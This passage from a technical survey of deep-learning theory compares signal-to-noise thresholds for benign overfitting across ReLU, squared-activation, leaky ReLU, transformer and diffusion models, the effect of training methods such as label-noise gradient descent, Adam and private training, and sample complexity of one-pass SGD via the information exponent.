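and the square of this is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), the ratio in the theorem. Averaging over more filters does not help much, because filters of the same sign have memorised largely the same noises.

With n = 100, d = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and a signal of length 20, and ignoring constant factors, the signal coefficient is 4% of each noise coefficient. The network therefore responds 25 times as strongly to the noise in a training example as to the signal. On a new example, the noise response shrinks to 1% of its training value, so the signal response is four times as large as the noise response. Memorisation is harmless here because the memorised noise hardly resembles the noise in new examples.

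The proof of the lower bound depends on the same quantity. Call a noise vector bad if the filters' response to it outweighs their response to the signal. A bad vector pushes the output one way regardless of the label, so the network is wrong on half of the examples that contain one. Kou and colleagues find a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ, such that for every ξ at least one of ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v is bad. The probabilities that each of these four vectors is bad therefore add up to at least one. Shifting Gaussian noise by v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03, so bad vectors have a probability of at least 0.22 and the error before label flips is at least 0.11.

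Such a short v exists only when the signal is weak. Changing the response by γ requires moving ξ along the memorised noises by about σ·√(nd)·SNR², which is σ times the signal-to-interference ratio.

Kou and colleagues also trained networks with ten filters of each sign on 20 examples, varying d from 100 to 1,100 and the signal norm from 1 to 11, and mapped the test error. The maps are better evidence for the existence of a boundary than for its exponent, because the predicted signal norm at the boundary grows like d^(1/4) and so changes by a factor of only 1.8 over that range of dimensions.

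### What a steeper activation costs

The table gives the signal norm at which each condition holds with equality, for n = 100 and σ = 1, with all constants and logarithms set to one.

| Activation | Condition | Norm needed at d = 1,000,000 (noise length 1,000) | Norm needed at d = 100,000,000 (noise length 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | n‖μ‖⁴ = σ⁴d | 10 | 32 |
| Squared ReLU | n·SNR² = 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
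| Cubed ReLU | n·SNR³ = 1 | 215 | 2,150 |

The comparison applies only to the exponents. When d grows a hundredfold, the ReLU network needs a signal about three times as long, and the other two need one ten times as long. Each entry could be off by a sizeable factor. For example, at the ReLU entry of 10, the averaging formula gives an error of 16%, which is neither success nor failure. The theorems for the steeper activations also require d to be at least of order n⁴, which is 100,000,000 here.

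The gap exists because coefficient growth compounds for the squared and higher-power activations but not for ReLU. In *Initialization Matters*, Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024) compare the growth patterns: the coefficients grow linearly for ReLU, exponentially for the squared activation, and faster than exponentially for higher powers. For example, a signal of length 30 with n = 100 and d = 1,000,000 has an SNR of 0.03. In the ReLU network, the signal coefficient ends at a few per cent of each noise coefficient, several times the interference of about 1%.

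With the squared activation, the signal's growth rate is also a few per cent of the noise's (4.5% by the formula in the previous section). But both responses now grow exponentially, so the ratio of their rates becomes an exponent. If the noise responses grow from 1/10,000 to order one, the signal response grows by a factor of 10,000^0.045 = 10^0.18, or about 1.5. It rises from 3 in a million to just below 5 in a million, which is about 2,000 times smaller than the interference. With the cubed activation, the signal response would grow by about 0.1% before the noise escapes.

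A ReLU filter therefore learns a weak signal in proportion to its strength, and even a small signal component is enough because it only has to exceed the interference on new data. Under a steeper activation, the signal component has to grow as fast as the memorised noise, and it starts much smaller.

The steeper activation has a compensating advantage when the signal dominates. The noise coefficients then stay near their starting size and cause almost no interference, whereas a ReLU network memorises every training example both above and below its threshold.

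### The same ratio in linear and leaky ReLU models

An active ReLU filter learns at a constant rate, so one would expect the network to behave much like a linear model. The threshold is the same one that Cao, Gu and Belkin found for the maximum-margin linear classifier on data without flipped labels. Chatterji and Long (2021) had already treated the linear case with flipped labels in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. The idea of keeping the examples' weights in the loss within a constant factor of each other comes from their proof.

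Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, extended the idea to two-layer networks. Each input is a single vector, yμ plus noise. The activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which has a positive slope everywhere, so each neuron learns from every example. For σ = 1 they bound the test error by p + 2·exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)), at any network width. Giraud and Verzelen had already shown that no method can improve on this bound for Gaussian data, except in the constants. Frei and colleagues proved only the upper bound for their network. Kou and colleagues also proved that learning fails below the threshold, and they replaced the smooth activation with the ordinary ReLU, which is flat on one side.

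Frei and colleagues also point out that the network in the 2022 analysis of the race between signal and noise never had to fit a wrong label, because the signal patch determined every label. The term "benign overfitting" is more literal when some labels are wrong.

How much harm wrong labels do depends on the strength of the signal, and the linear classifier shows this in a short calculation. Suppose the noise vectors are perpendicular to each other and to μ, and let a be the output that the signal produces in favour of the true label. To reach a margin of one, a correctly labelled example needs an extra 1 − a from its own noise, and a wrongly labelled one needs 1 + a. The squared length of the weights is then

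‖w‖² = a²/‖μ‖² + (n/(σ²d))·[(1 − p)(1 − a)² + p(1 + a)²].

The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weights that reach the margin. Minimizing their length over a gives a = (1 − 2p)·s/(1 + s), where s = n·SNR². For small s this is roughly (1 − 2p)·n·SNR², and each noise vector contributes about one, as in the ReLU network. The signal-to-interference ratio is then (1 − 2p)·√(nd)·SNR².

For large s the outcome depends on whether any labels are wrong. If all are correct, the noise contributions shrink as the signal takes over, and the ratio remains √(nd)·SNR² however strong the signal becomes. With wrong labels, a levels off at 1 − 2p, and the weights must keep a permanent record of the noise in the exceptions. The signal-to-interference ratio levels off at

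(1 − 2p)·√(d/(4p(1 − p)n)),

which no longer contains ‖μ‖. With a tenth of the labels wrong and d = 10n, that is about 4.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, proved that this levelling-off is real. Earlier theorems with wrong labels had covered only s well below one. For σ = 1, they show that the error in excess of p depends on

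pn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴),

and must be small when this sum is small. The first term is the floor left by the wrong labels and the last is the familiar threshold. The middle one appears because signal and noise share a single vector in their data, so that fresh noise also moves the output along μ.

The upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors in this sum, so this is the sharpest account of the transition for any of the trained classifiers here. For Gaussian noise and d well above n², overfitting is benign if ‖μ‖ grows faster than (d/n)^(1/4) and harmful if it does not. The bounds also hold without the assumption that all noise vectors have roughly the same length, but they require a larger d when the lengths vary widely.

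### Labels that defeat every linear classifier

The shared threshold would be unsurprising if a ReLU network could do only what a linear model can. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) studies a case where linear models fail. For perpendicular vectors a and b, the signal patch is a + b or −a − b when the label is +1, and a − b or −a + b when it is −1. The label depends on whether the signs of the two parts agree, which is XOR (exclusive or). An input x and its negative −x have the same label, so any linear classifier is right on exactly half of the examples.

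For the ReLU network, the threshold is still where n‖μ‖⁴ is of order σ⁴d, with ‖μ‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². Above it, the test error is within exp(−C·n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d)) of the flip rate p, and below it, the test error exceeds p by at least a constant.

The kink in the ReLU makes this possible. Averaging y·x over all examples gives zero here, as it did for phase retrieval in the first section, because x and −x cancel. But a filter that starts with a positive response to a + b doesn't respond to −a − b, so its average includes only one of the two and nothing cancels. Filters that start with a positive response to −a − b learn that vector instead. Each of the four signal vectors appears in a quarter of the examples, which increases the required n by a constant factor but doesn't change the powers.

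This first theorem requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2, which means the larger of ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² is less than three times the smaller. When one vector is much longer than the other, the two classes have nearly parallel signals, and a filter that learns one signal also responds to the other. Meng and colleagues treat that case separately, allowing the cosine to approach one at a rate of up to about 1/√n.

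### Training the output layer as well

All the networks so far keep their output weights fixed. Shang and colleagues train both layers of the ReLU network, starting every output weight at the same value v₀, and find that the threshold then depends on v₀. The dividing line is

v₀ ≈ n^(1/4) / (σ^(1/2)·d^(1/4)·m^(1/2)).

Above it, the output weights hardly change relative to their size, and the boundary again depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d, up to logarithms. Below it, the network generalises only if ‖μ‖² exceeds σ/(m·v₀²), so the signal must be stronger when v₀ is smaller.

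With n = 100, d = 1,000,000, σ = 1 and ten filters of each sign, the two conditions cross at v₀ = 0.03, where both require a signal norm of 10. Starting the output weights ten times smaller raises the required norm to 100. That is the table's entry for the squared activation, and it is also the upper limit of the norms the theorem covers, because Shang and colleagues assume that d exceeds n‖μ‖²/σ².

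The agreement makes sense because the gradient for a filter is proportional to its output weight, and the gradient for the output weight is proportional to the filter's response. When the output weights start small, a strong response leads to a larger output weight, which in turn makes the filter learn faster. The same compounding hurt weak signals under the squared activation, which Huang and colleagues chose partly to imitate the training of both layers. Starting with large output weights avoids this. A common starting scale of 1/√m lies above the dividing line whenever d is larger than n and σ = 1, so the fixed-output theorem should be the better guide to ordinary initialisation.

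### Does the dimension have to exceed n²?

The theorems of Kou et al., Frei et al., Meng et al. and Shang et al. all require d to be larger than n², up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 examples, n² is 2.5 billion. The condition guards against the worst case from the first section, in which the overlaps between training noises all have the same sign.

In random data the signs are mixed, so most of the overlaps cancel. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, use the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the noise vectors. These values limit how long or short any combination of the noise vectors can be, relative to the size of its coefficients. For noise vectors of length one, they stay between two positive constants once d is a sufficiently large multiple of n.

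Karhadkar and colleagues train a leaky ReLU network on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is exactly zero once an example has a margin of one. Gradient descent therefore stops after finitely many steps. They show that the norm of the final weights is at most a constant factor larger than that of the maximum-margin linear classifier, which limits how much the network can memorise. For noise vectors of length one, fitting all n labels from the noise takes weights with a squared norm of order n, while using the signal and memorising only the k wrong labels takes about 1/SNR² + k. If k is a small fraction of n and SNR² is at least of order 1/k, the second option needs much smaller weights, so the network has to use the signal. Its error on correctly labelled test data is then at most exp(−C·d/k), where C depends on the slope of the leaky side. They also prove a lower bound of the same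 form that holds however strong the signal is, as in the linear calculation.

The error is at least 1/8 when SNR² is below order 1/d, and their theorems leave the outcome open between 1/d and 1/k. The threshold n‖μ‖⁴ = σ⁴d corresponds to SNR² = 1/√(nd), the geometric mean of 1/n and 1/d, so it lies in this gap. With n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ten wrong labels, the theorems cover signal norms above about 300 and below about 1, up to constants, and the threshold is at 10. If d is only a few times n, the two ends of the gap are within a constant factor of each other. The result is therefore most precise in the range that the older theorems exclude.

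More recent work has moved further from the n² condition, mostly for models other than the ordinary ReLU classifier. Hashimoto (2025), in *Directional Convergence, Benign Overfitting of Gradient Descent*, studies leaky ReLU networks of fixed width and proves that under gradient descent the weights settle into a fixed direction as they grow. This was previously known only for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The error of the limiting classifier can then be bounded directly, without requiring the training data to be nearly perpendicular.

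In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026), the number of noise coordinates in linear regression only has to be much larger than n when the fit has the smallest Euclidean length. The condition on the signal is stricter than in classification, because a regression model has to get the size of its output right and a classifier needs only the sign. If the signal coordinates have a variance of order one, n must be much larger than the total noise variance σ²d, which corresponds to n·SNR² well above one.

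High-dimensional geometry can make memorised noise harmless, but a fixed dimension has too few directions to spread the noise across. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that nearly all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require a dimension well above the sample size. An exception is *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025), which proves that, for regression on inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere, both the training error and the excess test error vanish as the sample size grows. The result relies on specially designed initial weights.

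None of these results gives matching upper and lower bounds at n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) for the ordinary ReLU with d between n and n². Neither the interference calculation nor the averaging formula for the linear model requires d > n², so the threshold probably also holds for d between n and n². The hard part is showing that the noise coefficients remain balanced when the training noises overlap more.

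## Do other training methods and architectures move the boundary?

The thresholds so far are for full-batch gradient descent on small convolutional networks. They follow from the growth rules for the signal and noise coefficients, so a training method or architecture that changes those rules can move the boundary. In one case below, the condition on n·SNR² disappears. In others, the boundary also depends on a new quantity, such as the batch size or a privacy budget.

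### Flipping labels afresh at every step

With the squared activation, plain gradient descent memorises the noise when n·SNR² is small. Huang and colleagues avoid this with label-noise gradient descent, a modification that adds little computation. At every step, the method flips each training label with a small probability p, computes the gradient from the flipped labels, and then restores the true ones. The network cannot memorise these flips because they change from step to step, unlike the wrong labels of the previous section, which are fixed throughout training.

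Take an example whose output in favour of its true label is F. When the label is correct, the loss gives the example a weight g = 1/(1 + e^F). When the label is flipped, the weight is 1 − g and the update points the opposite way. Averaged over the flips, the push on the coefficients is

(1 − p)·g − p·(1 − g) = g − p.

Early in training, g is about 1/2, so signal and noise both grow slightly more slowly than without flips, but the noise still reaches order one first.

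Without flips, g would shrink towards zero and both would stop growing. With flips, the noise stops growing once g falls to p. For p = 0.1, that happens at an output of log 9, about 2.2. Above this level, the occasional flipped step lowers the output by more than the correct steps raise it, so the output stays near that level.

The average push on the signal is also g − p, so the signal's continued growth must come from a difference in the fluctuations. Each noise response belongs to a single example and takes the full effect of every flip of that example's label. Random percentage gains and losses shrink a quantity even when they average to zero. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. The noise responses therefore hold their level only if the average push stays slightly positive. A short calculation gives an average push of κ·p(1 − p), where κ = ησ²d/(nm) is the initial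 growth rate of the noise responses under plain gradient descent.

The signal receives the same slightly positive push, but it sums contributions from half the training set, where most of the flips cancel. The decay that fluctuations cause is also smaller for the signal by a factor of SNR². The signal response therefore keeps growing exponentially while the noise responses stay level.

Huang and colleagues use a martingale argument, which bounds how far a sequence of random steps can drift, to prove that the noise stays level. Their bound has the signal growing at a fixed multiple of η‖μ‖²/m, which requires g to exceed p by a constant amount. In the calculation above, the excess is only of order κ, which is at most about 1/(nm) for the step sizes in the theorem. The signal may therefore need many more steps than the theorem gives. The simulations do not test this because they used large steps,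 with κ about 0.06 in the main run.

The theorem covers the regime in which plain gradient descent ends with a test error of at least 0.24. With label flips, the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. The signal norm does not appear in this bound because a weak signal still reaches order one eventually, though halving the norm roughly quadruples the time it takes. The memorised noise remains but interferes little with new examples when d is large. The bound is informative only when d is much larger than n², which is not the case in the main simulation, where 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions give a d/n² of 0.05.

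The method has two drawbacks. First, the training loss stays at a constant level because no network can predict random flips. For p = 0.1, the average loss on the flipped labels cannot fall below 0.33. Second, training takes longer. Huang and colleagues estimate that plain gradient descent needs only a fraction of order n·SNR² of the steps that label-noise training needs. For a signal of length 3 in 10,000 dimensions with 100 examples, this fraction is 0.09, so label-noise training takes about eleven times as many steps, up to constants.

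In the simulation with 200 examples, where plain gradient descent had failed, randomly flipping labels with probability 0.1 kept the training loss oscillating around 0.5. The noise coefficients levelled off and test accuracy climbed steadily. Across a grid of sample sizes and SNRs, training with label noise reached perfect test accuracy over a wider range than plain gradient descent. The advantage persisted at flip rates of 0.3 and 0.4, with cubed and fourth-power activations, and in a three-layer ReLU network.

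Sharpness-aware minimisation is an older way to suppress memorisation. Each step moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights, which takes two gradient computations instead of one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this method prevents the network from memorising noise early in training. Huang and colleagues point out that the 2023 theorem requires a signal norm of at least order one, up to logarithmic factors, while their own theorem does not. The two theorems use different activation functions, so they do not compare the methods on the same network.

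### Adam and the size of the batch

Practitioners mostly train with Adam or AdamW, which divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. With small steps, every weight moves by about η per step regardless of the size of its gradient, almost as if the method used only the gradient's sign.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, using a variant of the two-patch data and an activation of power three or higher. The signal has length one and lies along a single coordinate. The noise occupies a small random set of s coordinates and is slightly shorter than the signal, which makes the task easy for plain gradient descent. The noise patch also contains a weak copy of the signal with the wrong sign.

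Under plain gradient descent, the response to each noise vector grows at a rate that includes a factor of 1/n, while the response to the signal has no such factor. Adam cancels this factor because the noise vectors are so sparse that they rarely share a coordinate. The speed at which a vector is learned then depends on the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Suppose the signal has a single nonzero entry of size 1 and the noise has 100 nonzero entries of typical size 0.1, so both have length one. One step raises the response to the signal by η and the response to the noise by about 8η. More examples do not help, because this comparison no longer depends on n.

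The result depends on the batch size B. If n/B stays bounded as n grows, Adam fits the training set perfectly but has a test error close to one half. The network fits the noise patches, including the wrong-signed copy of the signal. If n/B is at least of order log(1/c), where c is the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator for stability, the test error tends to zero.

Small batches help because every batch contains the signal, but each noise vector appears in only one batch per epoch. Over an epoch the signal response grows by about η·n/B. A noise response grows for one step, and then that gradient fades from the running averages. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, reverses the gain over the rest of the epoch, so noise responses never grow much beyond what a single step adds.

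Weight decay needs more careful tuning in Adam than in AdamW. Adam adds the decay term λw to the gradient before normalising the sum. At the start, the loss gradient is of order σ₀^(q−1) and the decay term is of order λσ₀. If λ is much larger than σ₀^(q−2), the decay term determines the sign of every update and training never leaves its starting point. AdamW applies the decay separately, so λ can be as large as order one, up to logarithms.

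### Private training

Differential privacy limits how much a single training record can influence the trained model. Replacing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε, called the privacy budget, means stricter privacy. The standard method for training with differential privacy adds Gaussian noise to every gradient, in an amount proportional to 1/ε.

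*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the convolutional network with activation power q > 2. The added noise accumulates in the weights, which changes the filters' responses and therefore their growth rates. This noise must be large enough to mask the contribution of any one example, including its long noise patch, so it changes the response to the signal by an amount proportional to (1 + 1/SNR)/(nε).

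With a privacy budget of ε, the network learns the signal if both n·SNR^q and nε·SNR are at least of order one, up to logarithms. The first is the condition for ordinary training, and privacy adds the second. The two are equally strict when ε = SNR^(q−1), which is 0.01 for q = 3 and an SNR of 0.1. Privacy therefore moves the boundary only when the budget is very small or the signal is strong.

Their simulations fit this pattern. At an SNR of 0.6, the two conditions cross at a privacy budget of 0.36. Training with budgets of 5 and 1 behaved much like ordinary training, but at a budget of 0.2 the noise coefficients no longer stayed below the signal coefficients. Raising the SNR to 3 at that budget restored signal learning. At an SNR of 0.2, the network memorised the noise with or without privacy. The agreement at 0.6 is only rough, because the theorem leaves its constants and logarithms unspecified.

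Private training usually clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. Ding and colleagues omit this step, so their privacy guarantee holds only with high probability over data drawn from the model, whereas the standard definition covers every possible dataset.

### Attention

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which for images are patches. Its attention layer scores each token against the others and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is a weighted average of the linearly mapped tokens, so the network can learn to ignore irrelevant patches.

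Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, train a two-layer transformer on inputs with a signal token and a noise token, with a fraction of the labels flipped. Overfitting is benign when n·SNR² is at least of order one and harmful when it is at most of order one. This is the same boundary as for the squared activation, probably for a similar reason. The transformer's output multiplies the attention weights by the mapped tokens, so growth in either factor speeds up growth in the other.

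The two conditions meet at order one, so the outcome there depends on constants that the theorems leave unspecified. The theorems also require a very large dimension d, which at the boundary must be at least n⁶, or 10¹² for 100 examples. In the harmful regime the test loss is at least 0.48 even when no labels are flipped. As with the first theorem for convolutional networks, this bounds the loss and not the share of misclassified examples.

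Adversarial training adds a second quantity, the maximum size τ of the change an attacker may make to each patch. At every step, it finds the worst allowed change to each training example and trains on the changed examples. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a transformer whose input has one signal patch and several noise patches.

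When τ is below about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the dimension in which attention compares patches, training behaves much as on clean data, and n·SNR² of order one is enough. For larger τ, up to a constant multiple of ‖μ‖, the attacks cancel the updates that would make attention separate signal from noise, so the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer reduces to a linear model. The theorem then requires n·SNR² to be at least of order 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss. It also requires more training steps, by a factor equal to the number of patches.

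In both cases the error on attacked test data is at most exp(−C·(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ²). The attacker can in effect shorten the signal by τ, so an attack half as long as the signal divides the exponent by four. The theory reportedly agrees with experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets.

### Diffusion models keep a balance

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Training adds Gaussian noise e to an image x, giving αx + βe, and the network learns to predict e. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares such a model with a classifier on two-patch data in which each class has its own signal vector. In both networks, a neuron with weight vector w responds to a patch with the square of their inner product. The classifier multiplies this response by a fixed output weight of ±1, while the diffusion model multiplies it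 by w.

If n·SNR² is above some constant, the classifier learns the signal and its noise responses tend to zero. If n·SNR² is below a smaller constant, it learns the noise and its signal responses tend to zero. The two thresholds differ only by a constant factor, whereas earlier theorems needed a logarithmic gap.

In the diffusion model, the ratio of signal to noise responses is of order n·SNR². The part of the loss that rewards correct predictions contains the average of ⟨w, αx + βe⟩²·⟨w, e⟩ over the added noise e. Terms with an odd power of e average to zero, leaving 2αβ·‖w‖²·⟨w, x⟩. This is linear in the response ⟨w, x⟩, so its slope does not depend on how large the response already is. Every response therefore grows linearly at first, at a rate proportional to ‖w‖²‖μ‖² for the signal and ‖w‖²σ²d/n for the noise in a training example. The ratio of the responses is still of order n·SNR²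 when the growth stops.

A ReLU classifier also keeps its coefficients at a ratio of order n·SNR², so its contrast with a diffusion model would be weaker.

Han and colleagues tested the classifier and the diffusion model with 30 examples in 1,000 dimensions. The classifier's noise responses quickly dominated at n·SNR² = 0.75, and its signal responses quickly dominated at 6.75. In both cases, the diffusion model's ratio of signal to noise responses settled at a value that followed n·SNR². The theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁷m⁵, which is far more than 1,000. It describes a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but doesn't show that the loss becomes small there.

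This balance does not make it harmless for a diffusion model to memorise its training set. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that the training and test losses can both be very small only if the sample size grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data. A diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly has learned the distribution of the training images alone, so it generates copies of them. Memorised noise can be harmless in a classifier, but a diffusion model reproduces it in the images it generates. Their result holds for any network and does not use the two-patch data, so it gives no threshold in SNR. It is compatible with Han and colleagues' result, because their small network does not fit its training data perfectly.

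### Evidence from images

Real images have no known μ or σ, so most experiments add artificial noise and use its strength as a proxy for the SNR.

| Training method | Network and data | Noise added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-noise gradient descent | VGG-16, 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | High-frequency noise in each image | Better than plain gradient descent at every noise level, with a gap that widens as noise grows |
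| Differentially private training | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise in training images only | Accuracy rises with the SNR at every budget |
| Diffusion model and classifier | Two-layer networks, 100 handwritten digits | A patch of pure noise joined to each digit | The classifier switches and the diffusion model learns both |
| Adam and AdamW | VGG16 and ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | None | Test error jumps above a critical batch size |

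CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and VGG and ResNet are deep convolutional networks. For the VGG-16 experiment, Huang and colleagues took 100 images from each class and computed their Fourier transforms. They added Gaussian noise to every component outside the low-frequency centre and transformed the images back. They then trained the network from scratch for 5,000 epochs of full-batch gradient descent, either on the true labels or with 20% of the labels flipped afresh at each step.

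The theory predicts the widening gap. But label flips also helped on the images with the least noise, where a theory of weak signals predicts no particular benefit, so part of the gain probably comes from a more general regularising effect. All runs used the same sample size, so the results do not establish whether the gap depends on n·SNR² or on some other combination.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 100 images with Gaussian noise in the borders. They varied the strength of both the digits and the noise, and label flips gave higher test accuracy at every setting. The signal and the noise occupy separate regions, as in the two-patch model, so this result supports the mechanism more directly than the VGG-16 runs do. But it is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, where object and background overlap and backgrounds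 can be informative.

Han and colleagues scaled each digit by a factor and placed a noise patch of the same size beside it. At a factor of 0.1, the classifier's output depended mostly on the noise patch, while the diffusion model reconstructed both patches. At 0.5, the classifier relied mostly on the digit. The experiment shows this switch on real digit shapes, but Han and colleagues built the separation into signal and noise themselves.

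In the private-training experiment, accuracy fell as the privacy budget shrank, especially when the images were noisy. For an SNR below one, the privacy condition is stricter than the ordinary one only when the budget is below one, up to constants and logarithms, so the threshold does not explain the loss of accuracy in the runs with budgets of 2, 4 and 8. Noisier training images would also lower accuracy on clean test images under almost any theory.

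Farghly and colleagues trained a full-sized image generator to convergence on a subset of CIFAR-10 and varied its width. Narrow networks produced poor images, intermediate ones generalised, and the widest reproduced training images exactly. This agrees with their theorem and shows that the limit on overfitting matters at realistic scale. In practice, stopping training early helps prevent this copying.

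The Adam experiments are the only ones in the table on unmodified images. Tang and colleagues also found that, at a batch size of 16, Adam's error rose sharply for weight decay above 0.05, while AdamW's stayed low up to 0.5. This matches the predicted difference between the two methods, although the theory cannot predict the values themselves. The batch-size result has other possible explanations, since large batches usually need larger learning rates and the largest of the three rates they tried was 0.0005. They also note that some modern vision networks train well with large batches despite the theorem, and suggest that architecture and normalisation layers may explain this.

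## How many samples does one pass of SGD need to find a hidden direction?

The networks in the previous sections trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, so they could memorise the noise. One-pass SGD uses each example only once, and its main obstacle is a weak signal at the start of training. In the single-index model, y = g(⟨x, θ*⟩), the weights start almost orthogonal to θ*, and each early gradient has only a very small component along it. The size of that component depends on the shape of the link function g.

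### The information exponent

Hermite polynomials describe this dependence exactly. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. When z is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of He_j averages to j! = 1·2·…·j. The j-th Hermite coefficient of a link function g is c_j = E[g(z)·He_j(z)], where E denotes the average over z. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which c_j is nonzero.

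For g(z) = z, the first coefficient is E[z²] = 1, so k = 1. For g(z) = z², the first coefficient is E[z³] = 0 and the second is E[z⁴ − z²] = 3 − 1 = 2, so k = 2. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, the first coefficient is E[z⁴ − 3z²] = 3 − 3 = 0, the second is 0 by symmetry and the third is 3! = 6, so k = 3. The cubic z³ has k = 1 because its first coefficient is 3. The common activation functions ReLU and sigmoid also have k = 1. Bounded functions can also have high exponents. For example, z²·exp(−z²) has k = 4.

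The exponent matters because of how Hermite polynomials respond to a partly aligned weight vector. Let w have length one and overlap m = ⟨w, θ*⟩. Then ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨θ*, x⟩ are two Gaussian numbers with correlation m, and the average of He_j(⟨w, x⟩)·He_j(⟨θ*, x⟩) is j!·m^j. For a model g(⟨w, x⟩) that uses the correct link function, the average product of prediction and label is therefore

c₀² + c₁²·m + (c₂²/2!)·m² + (c₃²/3!)·m³ + …

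Near m = 0, the lowest-order nonzero term in m dominates the change in loss. If k = 1, the fit improves in proportion to the overlap m, but if k = 3, the improvement is only of order m³, so the loss is almost flat around the equator, the set of weight vectors at right angles to θ*.

The exponent describes the limit of large d, so it can be a poor guide at a given d. The link function z³ − 3z + 0.01z has k = 1 because its first Hermite coefficient, 0.01, is nonzero. The slope of the sum above is then 0.0001 + 18m². At m = 1/√d, the second term is larger when d is below 180,000, so training in 1,000 dimensions starts as it would for k = 3.

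### One update of the overlap

Take the correlation loss, 1 − y·g(⟨w, x⟩), and let SGD return w to length one after every step. This variant is called spherical SGD. Let v be the negative gradient on one example with its component along w removed. The update is w ← (w + ηv)/‖w + ηv‖. Because v is perpendicular to w, the denominator is √(1 + η²‖v‖²), or about 1 + η²‖v‖²/2, and the overlap changes by

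m ← m + η⟨v, θ*⟩ − η²‖v‖²·m/2.

The average of ⟨v, θ*⟩ is close to the slope of the sum above, which is of order m^(k−1). Around that average, ⟨v, θ*⟩ fluctuates by an amount of order one from example to example. The vector v has d coordinates of order one, so ‖v‖² is of order d. Leaving out constants, one update is

m ← m + η·m^(k−1) ± η − η²·d·m.

The first change is the drift towards θ*. The second is a random change that averages to zero. The third is a decrease caused by renormalising. The step adds a long, mostly random vector to w, so shrinking the result back to length one also shrinks the part along θ*.

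The overlap m grows only if the drift exceeds the renormalisation loss, so the step size η must be below m^(k−2)/d. For k ≥ 3 this limit is smallest at the start, where m = 1/√d, so the largest usable step is d^(−k/2). For k = 2 the limit is 1/d at every overlap. For k = 1 it is smallest at the end, when m is close to one, and is again 1/d.

The drift determines the number of steps, which is also the number of samples because each step uses one fresh sample. For k ≥ 3 the overlap grows by the same kind of rule as the signal response under a steep activation function, so its escape time is 1/((k−2)·η·m₀^(k−2)). With η = d^(−k/2) and m₀ = 1/√d, this is of order d^(k/2)·d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k−1). For k = 2 the overlap grows by a factor of 1 + η per step and must grow by a factor of √d in total, which takes about log(√d)/η steps, of order d log d. For k = 1 the drift is constant and 1/η = d steps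 are enough.

| Information exponent | Example | Step size | Samples | Samples at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 1/d | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | 1/d | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d^(−3/2) | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | z²·exp(−z²) | d^(−2) | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

Each random kick is much larger than the drift, but the kicks partly cancel over many steps while the drifts add up. At d = 1,000 and k = 3, the starting overlap is 0.032 and the largest usable step is 0.000032. One update adds a drift of about 0.00000003 and a kick a thousand times larger. Because the kicks have random signs, a million of them add up to only about a thousand times one kick, or 0.032. The drifts also add up to 0.032, so both totals are as large as the starting overlap. A slightly smaller step keeps the accumulated kicks below the starting overlap but requires somewhat more samples.

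Ben Arous and colleagues proved these thresholds for a class of problems wider than single-index models. They assume that the average loss depends on w only through the overlap, that it decreases as the overlap rises from zero to one, and that the size of the gradient noise is bounded. One-pass SGD on the sphere then achieves strong recovery once n is well above d for k = 1, d·(log d)² for k = 2, and d^(k−1)·(log d)² for k ≥ 3. If n is well below d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, the largest overlap during the run tends to zero.

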